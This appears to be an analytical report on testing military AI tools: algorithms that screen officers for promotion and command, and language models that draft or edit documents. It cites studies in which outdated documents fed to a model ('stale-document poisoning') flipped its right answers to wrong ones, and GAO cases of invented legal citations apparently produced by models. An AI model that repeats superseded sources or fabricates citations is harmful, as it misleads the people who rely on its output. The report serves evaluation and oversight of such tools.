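In October 2025 the Army announced a pilot of similar screening for the boards that promote non-commissioned officers (sergeants and above). Software checks whether soldiers meet prerequisites such as schooling and job history, and an Army algorithm scores their evaluation reports, according to Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process*. The Army wants to screen out uncompetitive soldiers early so that board members can spend their time on the rest. Colonel Tom Malejko, the command's chief talent analytics officer, said that people would be part of each step and could override the computer, and that the Army needed more authority from Congress before using the tool for officer selections. The news site MeriTalk reported that the pilot is part of a wider reform meant to make boards "more efficient, focused, and transparent".

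Only some of what officials call AI here learns from data. The check for a required course applies a fixed rule, which a tester can compare with the regulation. Scoring a report is a prediction, so it needs statistical testing. The random forest produces a score and writes no text, so DefenseScoop's article is wrong to group it with generative AI models. Malejko called it "relatively naive" compared with ChatGPT and preferred it because staff could see why it had given a score.

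Malejko told DefenseScoop that the Army was "not using the algorithm necessarily to select individuals". That is a fair description for the officers invited through the tool, who still face a long assessment, but the tool's result is final for those left out unless somebody intervenes.

Major General Hope Rampy, the head of the command, said at the October 2025 conference that one year the algorithm left out military intelligence officers because of the wording in their evaluation reports, and staff had to invite more than 30 of them. In 2024 staff added only a handful of officers. Rampy said the algorithm had improved with new training data. That may well be true, but the number of additions counts only the omissions that people noticed. In 2023 the branches nominated "up-and-coming performers" whom they thought the tool had overlooked, so an officer whom nobody nominated could stay off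 the list.

### The Air Force and Navy trials

The Air Force's plans are less clear. Chief Master Sergeant of the Air Force David Wolfe, the service's senior enlisted leader, said in May 2026 that new uses of AI included promotion board screening and ranking, according to Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026). He said the service was "not letting AI pick" officers but was automating background processes so that people could see and judge the information more easily. MyBaseGuide, a website for military families, reported that the trials covered both enlisted and officer boards, while Military Times described only the officer process.

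Ranking a file is very different from laying it out clearly, because a ranking can determine which files get a careful reading even if none are removed. A tester should ask the Air Force whether a low rank can shorten or prevent a human reading, and what happens to files the software cannot process.

The Navy said in late April 2026 that it was expanding a pilot programme that recommends next jobs to sailors based on their skills and experience. Sailors make the choice, but may never learn about a suitable job that the tool did not recommend. *Machine Learning-Enabled Recommendations for the Air Force Officer Assignment System* (Calkins, Graham and colleagues, 2024) suggested experiments with similar recommendations and with an algorithm that matches officers' preferences with those of the offices that own the posts. It also advised collecting data on how satisfied each side was afterwards.

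Those data would give an assignment tool some ground truth, but only for the jobs people took. A tester could have the tool add to each sailor's list a few jobs chosen at random from those the sailor qualifies for, without marking them as random. If sailors choose the random jobs as often as the recommended ones and do equally well in them, the recommendations add little.

### RAND's Personnel Records Scoring System

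RAND researchers have developed systems that score Air Force personnel records. *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?* (Schulker, Lim and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that scored the narratives in performance reports. *The Personnel Records Scoring System* (Schulker, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system, PReSS, which reads officers' performance reports. It predicts promotion to lieutenant colonel and colonel, and the scores officers receive from the board that considers them for further military education.

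The simplest PReSS models record which terms a report contains and learn how those terms relate to past board decisions. They performed about as well as much more complex deep-learning models, and users could see which terms had produced a prediction. The researchers also proposed using the models to summarize the most significant statements in a record, including those that count against the person.

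Hyde, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers*, added enlisted personnel and combined the reports with administrative data. The models that used both sources performed best. Hyde and colleagues recommended putting the scoring system (PReSS) into use for field-grade officers (majors to colonels) and senior enlisted personnel.

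RAND's summaries describe the accuracy of both versions as "high" but give no figure. An office considering PReSS needs that figure and the share of candidates the board promoted, because a tool that predicted promotion for everyone would be right for that share of candidates. The office also needs to know how many of the people the board promoted were scored low by the tool, since it would lose them if it used PReSS to remove files.

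### RAND's safety framework

*Safe Use of Machine Learning for Air Force Human Resource Management*, another RAND volume, presents a framework for measuring and improving the safety of personnel tools. The researchers built machine-learning systems for officer promotion and education boards and used them to try it out. In the series' summary volume, Schulker, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management*, define a safe system as one that is accurate, fair and explainable. An office could apply their advice in this order:

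1. Decide what the board needs and what kind of help would meet that need. RAND advises giving priority to tools that summarise narrative records.
2. Measure accuracy on boards the model has not seen. For a promotion board, this means comparing predictions with decisions, and for an education board, comparing predicted scores with actual ones.
3. Measure fairness by comparing the errors for different groups.
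4. Check whether board members can understand why a file received its score. In the PReSS study, expert raters could recognise the key words and phrases behind the predictions.
5. Compare the results with published limits, and change the design if the tool falls outside them. RAND wants the Air Force to set limits for each class of use.
6. Start with a decision that matters less, or give the tool little influence, and increase one or the other gradually.

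The limits for the two boards should probably differ, because missing a place on a course can set an officer back, while failing to win promotion can end a career. RAND concluded from its trials that machine learning was feasible for existing Air Force personnel processes, which is a weaker claim than saying that a particular tool is safe to use.

The Army took a bolder approach than RAND recommends, because AutoCSL could remove officers from the competition for battalion command. The Army limited the risk by letting branches correct the list, but a summary tool would have left every file for the board to review.

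### Why past boards are weak ground truth

PReSS and AutoCSL both learn from human judgements, so a high score shows only that they agree with past readers, who may not have chosen the best people. Gelder and colleagues warn that a model trained on past decisions can repeat past errors and prejudices. Promotion standards also shift from year to year with the number of people a service needs, so the same file might succeed one year and fail the next.

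Suppose a board makes the right decision on 90% of files. A tool that was always right would match the board's decisions only 90% of the time. If a tool matches them on 95% of files it wasn't trained on, it must be reproducing at least half of the board's mistakes. It can do that only if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as undervaluing one specialty. Very high agreement may therefore be a warning sign. For the same reason, Hyde and colleagues go too far in calling PReSS an "objective benchmark" for decisions about people. It applies one standard consistently, but it learned that standard from earlier decisions.

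Better evidence comes from seeing how people below the cut-off perform. Gelder and colleagues describe a court case over a fitness test for transit police in Pennsylvania. The employer still had officers who had joined before the test was introduced and would not have passed it, so it could compare them with fitter colleagues. Between 70% and 90% of those who met the fitness standard succeeded on a set of job standards, compared with 5% to 20% of those who did not. The test was informative, but it would have excluded some effective officers.

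The Army could collect similar evidence by inviting a random sample of screened-out officers to the Command Assessment Program, without telling the assessors which officers these are. Even two or three successes among 20 would be a reason to change the tool. If none succeeded, up to about 14% of the screened-out officers could still be suitable, so the Army would need to repeat the test over several years.

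### Stock phrases as signals

Performance reports use a limited vocabulary, which makes them easier for software to read. RAND found that this was why simple models worked well. One common type of model gives each phrase a weight, adds up the weights to get a total *z*, and converts it into a probability of selection:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Suppose the model starts each report at zero, then adds 1.5 for the phrase "number one of 12 captains" and 1.0 for "ready for command now". A captain whose report contains both phrases scores 2.5, which converts to a 92% chance. Another captain's supervisor writes "I would give this officer my hardest job". This is high praise, but the model has no weight for it, so that captain stays at zero, or a 50% chance. The military intelligence officers may have lost their invitations in a similar way.

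The tool is therefore partly scoring the supervisor's writing. In the Marine Corps, two officers comment on each report, the first of whom is called the reporting senior (RS). Tierney (2019), in *Words Have Meaning*, complained that the second often wrote only "Concur with RS" and "Promote and retain". A board can learn almost nothing about the Marine from those comments. When GAO interviewed 19 promotion board members and 31 active duty officers, the board members said the reports gave them enough information, but some of the officers said misused or overused narrative could obscure how well a person performed.

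Human readers also look for these signals, so a model that recognises them may match a board's decisions closely. But a signal weakens once supervisors know which phrases a tool scores highly, and chatbots that draft evaluations could put those phrases in everyone's reports. A tester can look for supervisors who put their people in the top box but whose narratives consistently get low scores. Reading a few of those reports should show whether the people are weaker or the supervisor just writes differently.

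### Errors that fall on one group

A tool's errors can affect one specialty much more than others, as they did when the Army's algorithm left out military intelligence officers. In the example of 5,000 candidates, suppose the board would select a quarter of each group if it read every file. Suppose also that 12 of the 20 people wrongly removed work in intelligence.

| | Candidates | Board would select | Wrongly removed | Share of suitable people lost |
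|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 240 | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| All others | 4,760 | 1,190 | 8 | 0.7% |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,250 | 20 | 1.6% |

For a specialty this small, it makes sense to read every removed file instead of a random sample. The tester should repeat the comparison by specialty, sex, race, age and type of service, and for combinations of these, such as women in intelligence.

Leaving a characteristic out of the model does not remove bias. AutoCSL's developers did not train it on branch, race or gender, but kept those data to check for bias. The wording of a report can still reflect an officer's branch, and a model without branch data cannot adjust for that. Other fields can also stand in for the omitted characteristic. Gelder and colleagues describe a model of Navy officers' careers in which religious denomination appeared to matter more for predicting retention among non-white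 women than among white women. The researchers used the model to raise questions for further study, but a selection tool trained on the same fields could include that pattern in its scores.

Old data can also skew a model's predictions. Women could not serve in some combat jobs until recently, so old records contain few women with long careers in those jobs. Gelder and colleagues suggest training otherwise identical models on data that end five years ago, two years ago and today. If predictions for the same women differ a lot between the models, the older data are probably a poor basis for prediction.

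Even with good data, an office cannot make a tool treat groups equally in every respect. RAND's *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense* explains that different definitions of equity usually conflict, and that enforcing one tends to reduce overall accuracy. In the next example, the tool makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but a larger share of candidates are suitable in group A than in group B.

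| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable people | 400 | 200 |
| Suitable people removed | 40 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| Unsuitable people removed | 480 (80%) | 640 (80%) |
| Share of all candidates removed | 52% | 66% |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 7.7% | 3.0% |

Both groups can complain, because the tool removes a larger share of group B but makes mistakes in a larger share of its removals from group A. For a tool that removes files, the most useful measure is the share of each group's suitable people that it removes, because this shows their risk of losing a deserved chance. The office should choose the measure before it sees the results.

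Equal error rates would not show whether the underlying files are fair. Colonel Kristin Saling, who led the team behind AutoCSL, said women and minority officers tended to have weaker files than white men. One possible reason was that more of the white men had served in infantry and armour, where officers have better access to prestigious commands. She said the Army did not yet have enough information to know how much of the gap this explained.

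### The case against human-only boards

Human boards also have serious weaknesses. Rampy said that boards must review thousands of records and score soldiers who are "not even competitive". In the IDA study's fictional but closely researched account of a promotion board, members cannot digest every file, they overlook information, and fatigue affects their judgement. On real Air Force boards, large disagreements become rarer as the board goes on, because members settle on similar criteria. They may therefore judge early files by a different standard from late ones. The Marine Corps Association article *The Marine Corps Promotion Board Process* describes it as nearly certain that members' perspectives will change during a board.

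A tool can catch some of these errors. When AutoCSL's score differed sharply from a human reviewer's, Saling's team sometimes found that the reviewer had missed something or scored too harshly.

Removing files also gives readers more time for the others. A board with 10,000 minutes for 5,000 files can spend two minutes on each. Removing 1,000 files raises that to two and a half. If the extra 30 seconds per file corrects more than 20 decisions, or one in 200, the board makes fewer mistakes overall, even counting the 20 people wrongly removed. That is a small improvement to expect from the extra time, so this is a strong argument for screening. The people wrongly removed may also have been close to the cut-off, in which case the service loses little by promoting someone else, though each of them loses a great deal.

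An office can test whether more time helps by giving the same files to two panels with different time limits. It should also measure how often two panels with the same limit disagree, because the tool has to beat that rate. The office can also get some of the tool's benefit without removing any files. Gelder and colleagues suggest comparing a board's finished list with a model's predictions and checking the large differences. They caution that this check will miss any errors that the model and the board share.

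### Putting removed files back

The best direct test of a screening tool is to return a random sample of the files it removed to the board's pile before anyone starts reading. The returned files should be unmarked, because knowing which files the tool rejected could influence the board members' scores. The board then judges them against the same competitors and cut-off as every other file. Gelder and colleagues recommend random checks of this kind for cases that seem straightforward.

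In the example of 1,000 removals, 20 of them wrong, returning 200 files would on average bring back four people the board would have selected, and they could still win promotion. The board would read 4,200 files, so it would keep 80% of the time the tool saves. The estimate of wrong removals would be rough. If the board selects four of the 200, the total among the 1,000 is probably between six and 50.

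Some of the returned files will succeed because a reader was generous. To check for this, the office can have a second panel read the successful files, mixed with others from near the cut-off. If the sample still shows more errors than the limit the office set beforehand, the board reads all 1,000 removed files before the results become final, because the people outside the random sample deserve the same chance.

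### Changing one irrelevant fact

Testers can find some errors without knowing who deserved promotion. They copy a few hundred files, change one fact that should not matter, and run both versions through the tool. The Army says its controls stop the tool from using the racial or ethnic associations of a soldier's name. Testers could check that claim in an afternoon by replacing the names in 200 files and comparing the scores.

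The tester should measure the average change in score and also count how many people cross the removal line. If six of the 200 drop below the line when only the name changes, the tool fails 3% of them for an irrelevant reason, even if the average score barely moves. The tester can also vary pronouns, the name of a base, the order of two equivalent assignments, and whether a certificate is a typed entry or a scanned attachment.

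The tester should run the same test on wording. Experienced officers can rewrite the praise in infantry reports in the style that intelligence supervisors use, and confirm that a board would read both versions the same way. A large difference between the tool's scores for the two versions would have exposed the military intelligence problem before the Army sent out any invitations. The tester should also change relevant facts. If deleting a required course doesn't affect the eligibility result, the tool may not be reading that field.

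This method cannot detect unfairness that happened before anyone wrote the file. If an officer never got the chance to hold a command, her file will still lack one after "she" is changed to "he".

### An appeal that reveals the tool's part

According to Gelder and colleagues, officers whom a board does not select can appeal and can see the materials the board considers, but they cannot see the report on its decision-making. The paper asks whether they should also receive any scores that software produces about them. One argument for secrecy is that useful people might leave if they learned they ranked below average. An argument for disclosure is that people cannot improve without knowing how the service sees them. A person whose file never reached the board has an even stronger case for an explanation, because there were no confidential deliberations to protect.

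The notice should state that a tool removed the file, at which step, and why. A reason such as "No record of the senior leader course" lets a soldier send in the certificate. If the reason is "Score below 3.2," the notice should also identify the reports and phrases that lowered the score, because the score alone gives the soldier nothing to correct. These explanations are much easier to produce with a linear model or a random forest than with a more complex model.

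Someone with authority to restore the file should then read all of it before seeing the tool's score. The soldier needs enough time to appeal before the board finishes, or access to a later board that can grant the same promotion and date of rank. If the appeal reveals a fault that affects other files, such as unread scanned certificates, the office should search for everyone affected instead of waiting for them to complain.

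The office should record successful appeals by specialty and cause, but these records cannot replace the random sample. People can appeal only if they know the tool removed them, so the notice has to go to everyone it removed, whether or not they ask.

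## Checking documents written or summarised by language models

Chatbots now write some of the evaluation reports that screening tools score. Documents written by a language model are in one respect easier to check than a tool's judgement about a promotion or a gearbox, because the correct information is usually already available in a manual, regulation or service record. A checker can compare the document with that source, but doing so takes up some of the time that people use language models to save.

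### What language models write and look up

Leaders across the US forces use chatbots to write evaluations, awards, counselling statements and memos, according to Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), an opinion piece by the retired Army pilot Crispin Burke. Burke's evidence is a web search, which shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. Such documents were sometimes careless before chatbots too. Burke's first award for a change of station arrived two years late, and somebody had plainly written it for another officer and swapped the names.

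Reports to Congress are the use that officials praise most. DoD had to write about 1,400 of them in 2020, up from 500 in 2000 (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). Emil Michael claimed that a chatbot saves hours of work. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil and called the result "the best report we've written in the past five years", which is the team's opinion of its own work. Neither official said how many errors the reports contained.

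DoD developed GAMECHANGER, an application that searches the department's policy documents and identifies gaps, duplicates and conflicts between them. Wood and colleagues say it uses a language model mainly to find documents, and much less to write text.

Soldiers can ask the Army's Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Maintenance program (AIAM) how to fix a piece of equipment, and it answers from digitised manuals. They can also record faults for a supervisor to vet, see parts stocks, and pass a hard problem to a civilian specialist. Lawrence (2026), in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*, reported in October that the pilot had digitised 200 to 250 manuals. The Army plans to include about 7,500, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美陸軍導入 AI 輔助維護系統 加速裝備修繕提升妥善率* (2026), so the pilot covers about 3% of them. A first test is to ask about a vehicle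 whose manual has not been digitised. AIAM should decline to answer, and a confident answer would probably come from a similar vehicle's manual.

About 4,000 users have given feedback, and most asked the Army to add more systems or to adjust the maintenance procedures that AIAM offers. A tester should read the requests to adjust procedures closely, because some may be reports of wrong answers.

### Four errors and how they hide

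| Error | Example | Why it looks right |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or citation | An award mentions a course the sergeant never took | It has the form of a real entry |
| Omission | A summary of a travel rule drops the exception for reservists | Every sentence in the summary is true |
| Near-synonym for a legal term | "Dependents" becomes "family members" | The sentence reads as well as before |
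| Superseded source | An assistant quotes last year's manual | The quotation matches its source exactly |

An invented citation is the easiest error to detect, because anyone who looks for the source will fail to find it. Checking the draft line by line does not reveal omissions, because it covers only what the draft includes.

Replacing a term with a near-synonym is dangerous in regulations and contracts. Wood and colleagues warn that a single term may rest on a body of statute, treaty and case law, so a model that replaces it with a similar word can change what people are allowed to do. If a rule pays for a soldier's dependents to move house, a version with "family members" instead appears to cover a brother with a job and a home of his own, and a clerk who notices the change may even think it improves the style.

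A superseded source defeats the check that exposes the other errors. The reviewer opens the cited page, finds the sentence, and approves it.

### One wrong torque value

Suppose the third revision of a manual sets the torque for a hydraulic pump's mounting bolts at 45 newton metres. The bolts work loose in service, so the fourth revision raises the figure to 60, but an AI maintenance assistant still has the third revision.

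1. A mechanic asks for the torque. The assistant answers "45 newton metres" and cites the right paragraph of the old revision.
2. The mechanic tightens the bolts to 45. Software copies the figure into the maintenance form and sends the form to the unit's commander. A supervisor compares the form with the assistant, and the two agree.
3. A sergeant pastes the answer into the unit's checklist. An instructor at another base copies the checklist onto a training slide. Neither copy mentions a revision number.
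4. The bolts loosen and the pump leaks. A mechanic replaces it and records a pump failure.
5. The failure model learns that these pumps wear out early, the demand forecast rises, and the depot orders more of them.

商傳媒 reports that AIAM fills in forms automatically. This saves typing and prevents writing errors, but it also removes a chance for a mechanic to notice a wrong figure.

Loading the fourth revision improves only the assistant's later answers. An inspector can find the affected forms if each one records the revision the mechanic used. The checklist and the slide are harder to find, because the inspector would have to search for "45" near the pump's name or part number. The pump orders contain no torque value, so searching for that value would not find them.

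A wrong policy clause spreads in the same way. The phrase "family members" goes from a chatbot's summary into a briefing, from the briefing into a base's local policy, and from there into several hundred travel claims.

### Documented cases, and whether AI was to blame

The best-documented invented citations come from bid protests. A company that objects to the terms or the award of a federal contract can protest to GAO, which rules on the dispute. In GAO's *Oready, LLC* (2025), a small Las Vegas company had challenged three requests from the Interior Department for school staff, such as a speech therapist. Its filings contained three kinds of false citation:

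- Two cited decisions did not exist, and GAO had never issued their file numbers.
- One citation joined the name of a real company to the file number of a different company's case.
- One named a real decision correctly but misreported it. Oready wrote that GAO had upheld a protest about letters of intent. The decision had rejected a protest about past performance, and the words "letters of intent" do not appear in it.

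GAO asked Oready about 15 citations and then dismissed all three of its protests as an abuse of the process. It had already warned the company twice. In an earlier decision, GAO had concluded that Oready's errors bore "the hallmarks" of a language model, but the company blamed manual research by a small team without lawyers. The use of AI is therefore a strong inference, which Oready has not admitted. GAO said the real problem was the failure to verify the citations, whatever the company had used.

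Washington Technology (2025) counted nine protest decisions between May and October of that year that mentioned fabricated material. A later count by the law firm Burr & Forman, in *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation*, reached 12, including one in which Oready cited nonexistent pages of a document. GAO treated that as an ordinary factual mistake, so a search for rulings about AI would miss it. The problem has since reached military contracts. A company protesting over MAPS, an Army contract for professional services, used citations that GAO found consistent with AI use, according to Washington Technology's *File-naming blunders doomed MAPS protest, not ambiguities* (2026). The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over defence contracts, has faced the same problem, according to the law firm Smith Anderson's *You Can’t Spell Sanction without “A” and “I”*.

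These errors came to light because the opposing side in a protest has a reason to look up every citation and can check it against a public file of decisions. A report that one DoD office writes for another has no such opponent or public file, so any invented sources in it would probably go unnoticed for longer.

ProPublica reported in June 2025 that an engineer at the Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian department, had used a language model to mark contracts the department might cancel. The program gave the model only roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It concluded that more than a thousand contracts were worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. A reviewer could have caught this without reading a contract, because a thousand identical values would stand out in any sorted spreadsheet. Comparing the values with the department's payment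 records would have exposed the remaining errors.

AI's role in the Pentagon's review of its online images is less clear. In March 2025 the Associated Press obtained a list of more than 26,000 images marked for removal as diversity content. It included photographs of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, apparently because of the word "gay". A Pentagon spokesman later blamed AI tools and other software for some mistaken removals, but that doesn't establish that AI flagged these photographs. A simple keyword search would make the same mistake, while many language models would not, because they were trained on a lot of text about the *Enola Gay*.

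A language model can still do badly at this kind of screening. Rogelberg cites court documents showing that the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up to cut spending, used ChatGPT to flag diversity initiatives among federal grants. The department cancelled a museum's $350,000 grant to replace its heating and air conditioning.

### Damage from repeated edits

Regulations and annual reports pass through many offices, and each may ask a model for another change. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how such repeated edits affect a document.

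Their method doesn't require a correct answer to check each edit against. The researchers told a model to edit a document and then, in a new session, to undo the edit. For example, the model split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original. The researchers chained 10 of these round trips, or 20 edits, and scored how closely the final document matched the original. They tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and computer code.

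| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

About 80% of all the damage came from severe errors, defined as losses of at least 10 points in one round trip. The models often returned a document almost intact several times in a row and then ruined part of it, so a spot check that finds a few good edits is poor evidence that the next one will be good.

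The weaker models mostly lost content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors into it, which is harder to notice because the document stays the same length. Scores were also lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 750 words and 59.9 on documents of about 7,500. Giving four of the models tools to read files and run code lowered their scores by another six points on average, though the set-up was basic and a commercial product might well do better.

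The scoring gives extra weight to details that matter, such as the amount of butter in a recipe, so a score of 75 does not mean that a quarter of the sentences are wrong. The tasks were major reorganisations, which are much harder than fixing a paragraph. Models are also improving quickly, and GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 are only 16 months apart. Newer models have come out since, and an office should expect them to do better, but it should measure the improvement on its own documents. In this test, Python code was the only field in which most models could finish 20 edits with almost no damage.

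Two later benchmarks suggest that the problem persists in software built for office files. *DocOps* (2026) found that agents often made edits that looked right in place but left outdated or misplaced pages elsewhere. Some broke spreadsheet formulas or altered reference text they were supposed to leave alone. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight document-editing agents in Microsoft Word. Many struggled even with single edits, and the best system did worse when it had to combine several. *WordEval* used artificial documents, so its scores do not predict how often an agent would damage a real regulation.

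Summaries have a different weakness, which is that they can state findings more broadly than the original text does. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, overstated the scope of findings in 26% to 73% of cases, even when asked to be accurate. In a comparison with summaries written by people, the odds of an overbroad claim were nearly five times as high for the models. Usually the summary had left out a limit on the finding. A military equivalent would be summarising a trial result of "breakdowns fell on three ships" as "the tool reduces breakdowns". These models are now old, but the newer ones in the test tended to do worse than the older ones, so an office cannot assume that the fault has disappeared.

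### Does it help to limit a tool to retrieval?

*Stop Saying "AI"*, by Wood and colleagues, argues that the risk comes from letting a language model write, because it produces likely text and has no built-in tie to the truth. GAMECHANGER mostly finds documents, and the user then reads the official wording, so the paper judges that it meets a real need "without raising many concerns". The German armed forces' iFinder tool also writes answers. Wood and colleagues reject its maker's claim that it cannot invent anything because it works from the organisation's own validated documents.

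The Army's experience supports part of this. Colonel Cory Armstead told Lawrence that the first version of AIAM, which simply combined a publication with a model, produced "a lot of hallucinations". To reduce these, the developers, after several attempts, had the model navigate the manuals and pull text directly from them. Armstead gave no error rate for either version.

If the user sees the original passage, a search tool can't invent a rule or swap a legal term. It can still omit an exception to a rule by failing to return the document that contains it. A search tool alone also doesn't prevent the error with the old torque value, because that value does appear in a real manual.

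Search software usually ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that when an office amends a policy from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally close. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) tested the consequences with 100 questions about 34 software manuals and change logs. A model answering from passages found by ordinary retrieval got 58% right overall and 55% on the 20 questions about a specific version. A system that also stored each passage's version and the order of the versions got 90% right overall and answered all 20 correctly. The gap is wide, although the models were small or are now outdated, and 20 correct answers out of 20 are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

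Even a stronger model may not notice that a document is out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models on 317 questions in medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies to which the official answer had changed. The models answered each question first without a document and then with an outdated one. With no instruction to trust the document, 30% of a Llama model's right answers became wrong, as did 37% of a Qwen model's. When the models were told to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, got 83 medical questions right without a document, but 74 of those answers became wrong when it was given a single outdated one.

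The instruction to follow the document is a standard way to stop a model from inventing things, but the more closely a tool follows its manuals, the more faithfully it will repeat an outdated one. A military assistant may also do worse than the models in this test, because they had the right answer beforehand. A model that has never been given the new torque value has nothing to check the old manual against.

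The same experiment weakens the claim by Wood and colleagues that a model's output is "certainly not anchored to truth" even when its documents are sound. When given a current document, the four open models tested followed it in 97% to 100% of trials. The questions were short and had clear answers, so the result does not prove iFinder's maker right. But it suggests that choosing the right document matters at least as much as keeping the model from writing.

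An office should store an end date, such as "valid until 14 March 2026", with every superseded passage and show it to the model, because printing a date on each document is not enough. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and dated the question either before or after the rule changed. The dates alone made little difference. When the prompt included the date the document stopped applying, the larger Qwen model gave the right answer for both question dates in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

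Software can also keep old passages out of the search. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a program that stores each fact as a subject, a property and a value, such as "pump mounting bolt, torque, 45". When a new value arrives for the same subject and property, the program retires the old one. Ordinary retrieval gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time when it had to answer, and 5% to 30% when it could decline. With the retirement rule, the figure was 0 to 3%. Yadav's company makes the program, and the test used a small model and facts written from templates, with every sign of their age removed. Real manuals have dates and revision numbers, but they also have tables, footnotes and exceptions that do not fit the subject, property and value format.

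The difference between the forced and the free answers is itself useful. AIAM can pass a question to a specialist, so its developers can let it decline to answer. A tester should therefore rate a refusal far above an outdated torque value.

Some old editions need to be kept, because a contract signed in 2019 may still follow the clause in force that year, and an aircraft that has not had a modification may need the earlier procedure. The tool has to prompt the user for the date or configuration the question is about. GAMECHANGER's feature for showing conflicts between policies could help, because a user who sees both versions knows to choose between them.

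### A checking procedure

The draft comes with a list that links every factual claim to a passage, identified by document, edition and paragraph. The model can produce the list, but software or a person has to confirm it. Four lines from an invented report show what the list can reveal.

| Claim in the draft | Linked passage | Edition in force? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet flew 12,400 hours | Annual summary: "12,400" | Yes | Passes |
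| Family members may travel | Travel rule: "dependents" | Yes | The term has changed |
| Tighten the bolts to 45 newton metres | Manual, third revision: "45" | No | Replace with the current value |
| Units reported no shortages | None | | Find a source or delete |

The Oready filings show why a citation needs more than one check. The checker has to confirm that the source exists, that its name and number match, and that it supports the claim. Software can check the first two against an index, but a person usually has to read the source to check the third.

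Simple software is well suited to checking numbers and defined terms. It extracts each figure with its unit and what it measures, then searches the linked passage for the same combination. Matching the figure alone is not enough, because 12,400 may appear in the passage but refer to another squadron. The office also lists the words that carry legal weight, including "shall", "should" and "may", and the software flags any sentence where the draft uses a different one from the source. The software will raise some false alarms over rounding and converted units, which a clerk can clear quickly.

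A second language model may help by suggesting passages to look at, but an office shouldn't let its approval replace an exact comparison. Laban and colleagues tried GPT 5.4 as a judge of how much a document had changed, along with other general-purpose measures, and none explained more than 25% of the variation in the detailed scores.

To check the version date, software looks up each cited edition in the current index both when the report is drafted and on the day of release. If a report takes six weeks to clear, a rule can change in that time. The index must come from the office that issues the documents, because a copy inside the assistant would repeat the assistant's mistake. The paper manuals that the Army is keeping as a backup for AIAM are a useful second source only if someone updates them too.

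Finding omissions requires starting from the source. A person who has not seen the draft reads the source and lists what a summary must contain, such as warnings, exceptions, conditions and deadlines. The checker then looks for each item in the draft. If the draft contains 21 of 24 items, it omits 12.5% of them, and the list shows which three to restore.

That list may be incomplete as well, and two independent readers can estimate by how much. If the first lists *a* points, the second lists *b*, and *c* points are on both lists, the estimated total is

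*N* = *a* × *b* / *c*.

If one reader lists 20 points, the other lists 18, and 15 are on both lists, the estimated total *N* is 24. The two lists together contain 23 different points, so the readers have probably missed about one. The estimate is too low if both readers notice the same obvious points and overlook the same obscure ones, which is likely when they have had the same training.

A search tool needs a similar test. The office writes perhaps 50 questions for which experts already know every relevant document, including some where a rule is in one regulation and its exception is in another. It then counts how many of the relevant documents the tool returns.

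When a model edits an existing document, software should compare the whole text before and after, and someone should explain every change outside the part the model was asked to edit. An office can also use the round-trip method to test a tool before accepting it. The office has the tool split an equipment list by unit and merge it again 10 times, then compares the result with the original. This test needs no experts or answer key, but it cannot reveal errors that were already in the list. The office should keep the test documents and repeat the test if the supplier replaces the model.

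Checking every claim in a model-drafted report can still take much less time than writing the report by hand. If a report to Congress contains 300 factual claims and each takes six minutes to check, checking takes 30 hours. With five hours of drafting, the total is 35 hours, compared with the 200 Michael gave for writing one by hand. A job description doesn't need such thorough checking, but a torque value needs more. For torque values, the safest design is for the model to find the paragraph and the software to display it word for word, with its revision number, from the manual in force that day.

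## Designing human review that finds errors

Most offices that use AI have a person approve each output before anyone acts on it. Pan and colleagues studied 86 AI systems in use across 26 fields and found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

Approval can work well. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, so reviewers had good reason to look for them.

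*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which approval worked much less well. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

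### Cadets, doctors and clerical checkers

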